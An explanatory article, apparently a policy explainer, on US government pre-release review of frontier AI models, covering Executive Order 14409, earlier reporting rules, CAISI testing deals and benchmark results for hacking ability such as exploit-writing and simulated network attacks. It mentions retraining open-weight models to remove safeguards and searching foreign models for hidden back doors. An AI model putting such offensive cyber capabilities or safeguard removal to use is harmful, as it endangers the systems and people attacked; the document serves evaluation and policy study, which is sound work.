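# Government Requests to Review Frontier AI Models Before Release: Executive Orders, Classified Benchmarks and Developer Behaviour

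## Why does the US government want to see AI models before they are released?

In a pre-release review, a government examines an AI model before the developer offers it to customers or the public. These reviews are mostly voluntary in the United States. Federal testers have had agreements with individual developers since August 2024. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government any model whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies and cannot by itself create new legal duties for private companies.

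The review concerns frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, defines these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when better ones appear. The think tank says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead among US developers. It says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

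These models are general-purpose, so their helpful and harmful uses are hard to separate. A model that can find and fix faults in a large program can also find them for someone who wants to break in. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by the Center for American Progress, sorts the risks of frontier models into deliberate misuse, malfunction (including loss of human control) and broad effects on society such as job losses. US pre-release review has focused mainly on misuse and, since 2026, especially on hacking.

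### What release changes

Most leading US developers keep their models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training, on their own servers and sell access. This lets them add filters, close the accounts of abusive users or withdraw a model after release. However, these measures can't undo earlier misuse. An attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software will still know about the flaw.

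Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are even harder to correct after release. Anyone can download a copy, run it where the developer can't monitor it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks). The developer can delete the original download page, but the copies stay in circulation. Testing must therefore happen before publication if the results are to change the model people receive, although later tests can still warn them.

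Software defence is also slow, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and persuade users to install it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security researchers used an unreleased model to find thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. At the time of writing, the programs' maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. If attackers and defenders get such a model on the same day, the attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Giving defenders a head start is therefore a reason, separate from testing, for the government and companies that run important systems to have early access.

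### What an outside tester can find

Developers test their own models, often at length. One reason for the government to test them too is that developers do not choose all of a model's abilities. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train its model to break into software, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company therefore cannot identify every danger from its training plan, and it may not think to test for all of them.

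Government testers also know things that companies do not. Judging whether a model would help someone attack a military network or build a weapon may take classified knowledge of how such attacks and weapons work. Government testers can also ask for versions of a model that ordinary outsiders never see. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers learn what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, as well as how often the ordinary product refuses dangerous requests.

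Developers under pressure from competitors also have reasons to launch quickly, and they choose which of their test results to publish. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The argument also applies to government testers if they keep their findings secret, because the public then has to trust the government as well as the developer.

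The Congressional Research Service says in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that early review may catch vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner. It warns that reviews could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal computer systems would give hostile hackers an attractive target.

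### The agencies and their powers

Four federal bodies recur in this history, and only one of them has much power to compel a developer.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA's director decides how capable at hacking a model must be for the order to cover it. The Congressional Research Service reports that a presidential memorandum signed three days later also directs the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The NSA can test and grade the models that developers hand over, but the order gives it no power to demand a model or stop a launch.

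The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must follow to secure their computer systems, but these directives do not bind AI developers. It offers tools, services and advice to hospitals, banks, water companies and state governments. CISA is interested in early access to AI models mainly because it would like to know about new threats in advance and have the same tools as attackers.

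The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the publicly known testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. CAISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot require companies to submit models or block their release, and it sees only what developers agree to show it. Its work also covers risks other than hacking. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The spelling "CAISSI" in that October headline may reflect another change of name.

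The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, is the body with legal authority. It enforces export controls, which limit the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) notes that these rules also cover "deemed exports", so giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. The bureau has no general power to license the sale of AI to Americans. But AI companies employ foreign engineers and serve customers worldwide, so an export restriction can disrupt much more than foreign sales.

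The bureau nearly used this power on models themselves before 2026. A rule issued under President Joe Biden would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The first federal arrangement for frontier models required companies to give the government reports, but not the models themselves. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy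 or public health.

The executive order could impose a duty on private companies because it instructed an agency to use a power that Congress had already granted. That power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prepare US industry to support national defence. The Act allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what American industry can do.

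Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters theoretically able to perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, though it would take longer in practice.

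This kind of threshold is useful because a company can work out in advance whether it applies. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since two models trained with equal computing power can have quite different capabilities.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government what training they were doing and planning, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights from theft or interference. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include anything the company had learned about whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence people or events, or copy itself.

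The Commerce Department carried this out with a survey. Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford University in January 2024 that companies would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model", as quoted in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The department sent out the survey on 26 January. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Act to "compel" the reports.

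In September 2024 the export control bureau proposed making the exercise regular. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a draft rule published in the Federal Register, would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of training runs above 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The rule would therefore have covered very little at first and was aimed mainly at future models.

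It did not require any company to give officials access to a model or to delay a launch. The public could not learn much from it either, because the Act generally forbids the government to publish what it collects this way.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The bureau had not yet finalized its reporting rule. The revocation ended the presidential instruction to collect reports but could not change the Defense Production Act.

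### Testing by agreement

A second arrangement began while the reporting duty was still in force and outlasted it. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these agreements, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

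The government invited the two companies to take part, and both accepted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. They applied to each "major new model", but no published figure for computing power or test scores defined that term. The government gave up compulsion and in return got to use the models themselves, which Order 14110 had never required. The Congressional Research Service points to two weaknesses: the agreements left out some frontier developers, and they did not provide for a public account of the testing.

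The institute continued under the new president with a different name and emphasis. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he presented the change as good for innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The renaming created no new duty for developers, but testing remained part of the centre's job. The department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre was also to study foreign rivals' systems and search them for hidden back doors.

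On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These were also voluntary and had no published threshold. NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the new administration's instructions. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings, which went beyond the unclassified role of 2025, and let experts from across the government take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

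By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced, unreleased models. The total appears to include assessments made after release, so we cannot tell from it how many models the government saw in advance. But the evaluations of unreleased models show that pre-release access was already a working practice a month before Order 14409. The consultancy EY likewise says in *Executive order on “Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security”* (2026) that the order formalised an opportunity some developers had already taken up.

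### Anthropic holds back Mythos

The subject became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which only the most skilled humans still surpassed. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

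Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working attack in the morning.

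An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to do something the program's makers never intended. Mythos Preview's largest improvement over earlier models was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. A later paper, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), names this skill, particularly the ability to join separate steps into a complete attack, as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

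Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, and outsiders could check little of the evidence at the time because publishing unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. The company therefore published cryptographic hashes of some findings so that readers could later confirm it had them in April. It also paid outside security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

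Independent work has mostly supported the developer's claim, while also showing limits to the danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model improved on earlier frontier models, significantly so in simulated attacks that take many steps. The research group Epoch AI, which collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, called the model a major advance in developing exploits. However, the British tests also found that the model could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, as Help Net Security reports in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

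Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Anthropic hoped to release models of this strength widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified.

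Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the model and delayed its wider release before any executive order asked for these steps. The order that included both as main elements came eight weeks later. The company gave its own test results as the reasons for its decision, but it also said in April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, so private government advice may have influenced it. Any estimate of how government requests affect developers has to account for the fact that at least one developer had started without them.

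*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos helped inspire a first draft order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from. EY attributes that retreat to worries among White House officials and in the industry about the effect on innovation. Trump signed the revised version, Order 14409, on 2 June. Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations the same day (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

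## What does the June 2026 order ask developers to do?

Section 3 of Order 14409, which deals with pre-release review, requires federal agencies to design a voluntary procedure for developers. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to the model, and help choose which organisations get access next. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the order contains no penalty for opting out and no authority to delay or block a release.

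### Who designs the review

Section 3 gives the job to the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and the homeland security secretary. The secretary of war acts through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA. The three secretaries must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science and technology adviser and the commerce secretary. They had 60 days, until 1 August according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order.

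The Commerce Department therefore has only a consulting role, although its testing centre, CAISI, was already examining unreleased models. The order does not mention CAISI. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues warn that a parallel testing track could leave companies unsure which agency to work with.

Under clause 3(a), the agencies must create a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". As worded, the clause gives the NSA's director the final decision on that threshold, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as also covering the decision on each model. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

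A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models". This suggests that companies could run the tests themselves, but the order does not guarantee that.

The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet it. The White House stressed this narrow scope in a social media post, writing "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

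### What a developer may do

Clause 3(b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The threshold for coverage is secret, unlike the 2023 computing threshold, and Latham & Watkins think officials may never disclose it, so a company can't work out the answer for itself. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for the government's answer and gives developers little means of challenging it.

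The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order does not define "access", which could mean sending questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers or receiving a copy of the weights. Latham & Watkins expects the limits on government access to weights to be an important factor in many developers' decisions about whether to take part.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk (someone with permission to use the model leaking or stealing it). It also calls for limits on use and disclosure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises developers to study the terms before opting in, because developers and the government still had to negotiate the details. Foreign developers' own governments may also object to them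 giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

These promises are hard to enforce through the order itself because Section 5 contains the usual statement that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. A developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a contract or another law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, also suggest that developers preparing to take part consider which staff will need security clearances.

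Finally, the developer may work with the government to select the "trusted partners" that get the model early. Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for selecting partners.

Early access can be worth a lot to a company whose competitors have to wait. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned while the order was still a draft that giving officials a say in who got early access would let them "pick winners and losers", though they thought the security benefits justified the risk. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that he welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as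 Anthropic. Wilson Sonsini expects that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation in return.

### The clause against licensing

Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance here means official approval before launch.

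Under the clause, an agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but it keeps any power it has under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. This is narrower than the general ban some accounts describe. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, for example, says the language "explicitly prohibits" licensing. Wilson Sonsini notes that the clause does not address export controls, and considers a model with advanced hacking abilities a strong candidate for them. The clause alone therefore could not guarantee that the review would stay voluntary in practice.

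### The 30-day clock

Under the text the White House published, the government would see models up to 30 days before the day on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Much of the press, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and O'Brien's report, said it would see them up to 30 days before the public. Latham & Watkins pointed out the difference the day after the signing.

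Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. The government's access can begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partners get the model and 44 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, access would begin on 15 September, only 16 days before the partners got the model.

This difference grows the longer the partner stage lasts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April and had still not released it generally when Trump signed the order on 2 June. If the order had already applied, the government could have had the model from 8 March, more than twelve weeks before any public release.

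Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered its model for a week would still be within the order's terms. The order sets no length for the partner stage, and no starting point for the 30-day period if a developer has no partners and plans to release straight to the public.

Hayes and colleagues warn businesses that the wait for a new model could exceed 30 days, because public release typically follows the partner stage. However, early access would delay a launch by less than the full access period if the developer handed over a nearly finished model while its own staff were still testing it. Levi and colleagues recommend considering whether release schedules should allow for the review.

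### What the government wants the models for

Most of the order concerns defending computer systems. Section 2 gave the agencies responsible for military, intelligence and civilian federal networks 30 days to make defending those networks a priority. It also directed CISA to help other agencies, state and local authorities, and critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples of such operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

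The same section created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators may take part. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws so that teams do not unknowingly scan the same program, and it confirms which reported flaws are real. It then helps decide which repairs come first and gets them to users. In July, CyberScoop reported that the administration had unveiled the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle, and that it was already receiving intelligence on flaws and prioritising repairs.

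In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren sees early access to a model and the clearinghouse as an attempt to give defenders a head start over attackers. He doubts the head start will be long enough to fix much, because water companies and school districts often fail to install even the patches they already have. Other developers, including those that publish their weights, may also soon match that model's abilities.

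Staffing is another constraint. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since Trump's second term began. The order directs the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists through a programme called the US Tech Force, which had hired ten people so far, according to Washington Technology. Ferren suggests that the Treasury got the clearinghouse partly because it was one of the few places with capacity left. Sara Ann Brackett, writing in the Atlantic Council collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, expects the clearinghouse to cause confusion, because CISA and NIST already duplicate some of each other's work on software flaws and the existing national database has a historically large backlog.

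The order does not specify what officials may do with a model during their 30 days. The White House presents the review as a defensive measure, but the NSA also spies on foreign computer networks. Jen Roberts, another contributor to the collection, thinks testing every leading model's offensive abilities before release would give the United States a significant intelligence advantage and influence its defensive and offensive planning. The protections in clause 3(b) include requirements on "use", so a developer could try to negotiate a limit on how officials use its model.

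### What the text leaves open

The largest gap in the signed order is that it does not say what should happen if a model is found to be dangerous. If the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid, for example, the order would not tell the agency to recommend a delay or the developer to fix the model. The omission was deliberate. Before the planned signing in May, Mitchell reported, citing people familiar with the draft, that the order would put off deciding what to do about a model that officials judged dangerous.

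The order also leaves unclear whether a developer that has started a review should wait for it to finish. The 30 days count back from a planned date, which the developer can change, so under the order a company could hand over its model on 1 September and release it to everyone on 10 September. The agencies could ask for a promise to wait as part of the voluntary framework, but the order does not tell them to.

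The order leaves open whether a model that has already been reviewed should go through review again after it changes. Developers update their models often, and an update can add abilities. Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says a model's abilities also change with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and with the software around it. A model that seems unremarkable when tested in isolation could become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other programs and lets it act by itself. He argues that officials should assess the whole system, but warns that too broad a definition of a new model would overwhelm the few people able to do the reviews.

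The order's sequence of access, from government to partners to the public, does not suit open-weight models well. A developer could share the weights privately with the government and then with partners, but partners would have to report any serious problem before the developer published the weights. The order has no separate provision for such models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the framework did not yet include open models but might later.

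### The draft that Trump declined to sign

Officials had considered much stronger measures. According to Mitchell, one earlier draft would have required developers to give the government early access, and some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that others had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

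By 20 May the plan was voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers would share their models "at least 90 days before public release". The draft order, which soon leaked, asked for less. The full text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* allows the government "up to 90 days" of access before a model's release to trusted partners. If partners were due to get a model on 1 October, the government's access could have begun on 3 July at the earliest.

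The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that it cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The best-documented opponent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in March but kept his influence. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, and that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American developers. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also quotes an unnamed source who said Trump himself "just hates regulation".

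Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also influenced the decision. Axios reported that both spoke to Trump between the Wednesday night and the Thursday morning of the planned signing. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* says they helped persuade the White House against signing, and that economic officials and the vice president's staff were receptive. Musk denied it, writing that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg's conversation also came afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). The reports of their influence rest on unnamed sources and the denials come from interested parties, so the two men's role remains uncertain.

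The industry was divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system. Some objections were practical. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws, and whether giving the US government a model for 90 days would prevent a developer from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, a lot for any testing body to handle. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures, by contrast, had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

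Senior officials revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were growing more powerful and that a policy could not be postponed forever. Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday 1 June. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days and approved the order that night. Aides drafted the final wording the next morning, and Trump signed it without a ceremony.

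The final order is almost the same as the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The final order cuts the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. It also requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, whereas the draft named only the director.

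The leaked draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, in the same words, so the clause was not a concession won after 21 May. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for this language. If so, they either got it into the text before the cancelled signing or defended it afterwards against people who wanted a compulsory review. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had gained little beyond the shorter period, saying he "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war".

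## How can a classified benchmark decide which models are covered?

To find out whether Order 14409 covers a model, testers would run the model on a set of hacking tasks and compare its score with a pass mark. The NSA has published neither the tasks nor the pass mark, so outsiders do not know how many tasks there are or whether they resemble any public test. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the things the government had not explained.

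However, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published methods and results for similar tests. Their work shows what such a benchmark can measure and how much the result depends on the testers' choices, although the NSA may use entirely different methods.

### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The simplest hacking tests are puzzles called "capture the flag". Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A computer can mark the answer, since the flag is either right or wrong. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.

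AISI grades its own puzzles by the human skill they require. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a year later, completed them 73% of the time. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, describes a similar change. In an earlier RAND study, people generally struggled with a set of puzzles even with an AI model's help. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and act on the results, later solved each of those puzzles in under an hour.

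A puzzle tests one skill in a program deliberately made vulnerable. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, instead uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for 16 milestones, which start with steps such as crashing the program and end with arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes on the target.

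ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so it does not measure how well a model finds new ones. Finding new flaws is harder to score because there is no list of them to compare the model's reports against. An expert has to check each report, as Anthropic's contractors did for 198 of Mythos Preview's findings.

CAISI's results for both tests show how the choice of test affects the ranking. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much a score would typically vary by chance.

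| Model | CTF-Archive (puzzles solved) | ExploitBench (marks won) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 57.2% ± 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 38.1% ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | 39.3% ± 2.9 | 21.4% ± 0.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both clear a 50% pass mark on the puzzles, but only Mythos Preview would clear it on ExploitBench. Opus 4.8 is so close to 50% on the puzzles that retesting could easily change whether it passes. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly, while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that sceptics used the two models' similar scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

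Whether a model is covered can also depend on the scoring rule. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 32% of the marks on ExploitBench. But Kimi K3 would score zero if an agency counted only complete attacks, because it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on 20 on average.

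Real attackers usually need many steps to get from one weak machine to the systems they want. Testers imitate this with a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with weaknesses arranged in a chain. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. By July, Kimi K3 had finished it once in 10 attempts.

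The range is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no staff or software defending it, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI therefore concludes that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has gained access, but can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

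### How testers' choices change the score

Testers have to limit how long a model may work, usually by setting a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

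AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pass mark were 20%, whether the order covered that model would depend only on the token budget. The larger budget isn't very expensive. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost around $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 285 puzzles would cost about $14,000.

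A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks, because models need more tokens for work that takes people longer. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also measures a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours by AISI's earlier count, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, but the effect of the budget is still large.

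*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance on the ranges improved steadily with more computing power and did not plateau. A score from a range therefore shows the least a model can do, and the model might do more with a larger computing budget.

The result also depends on the software around the model, which lets it run commands, keeps track of earlier steps and may prompt it to continue when it stops too soon. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, surrounding software and token budgets. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report with AISI, although the model and the benchmark had the same names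 in both.

Safeguards can hide a capability, because a model that refuses a task gets no credit for it. CAISI therefore tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters switched off. It did not remove the refusal behaviour that the developers had trained into the models, so the scores may still be a little low.

Finally, the result depends on which version of the model is tested. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With only ten attempts, that difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had managed before. A developer that submits an early version could therefore get a result that is out of date by launch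 day. Fortune (2026) reports that officials have asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible.

### From scores to a threshold

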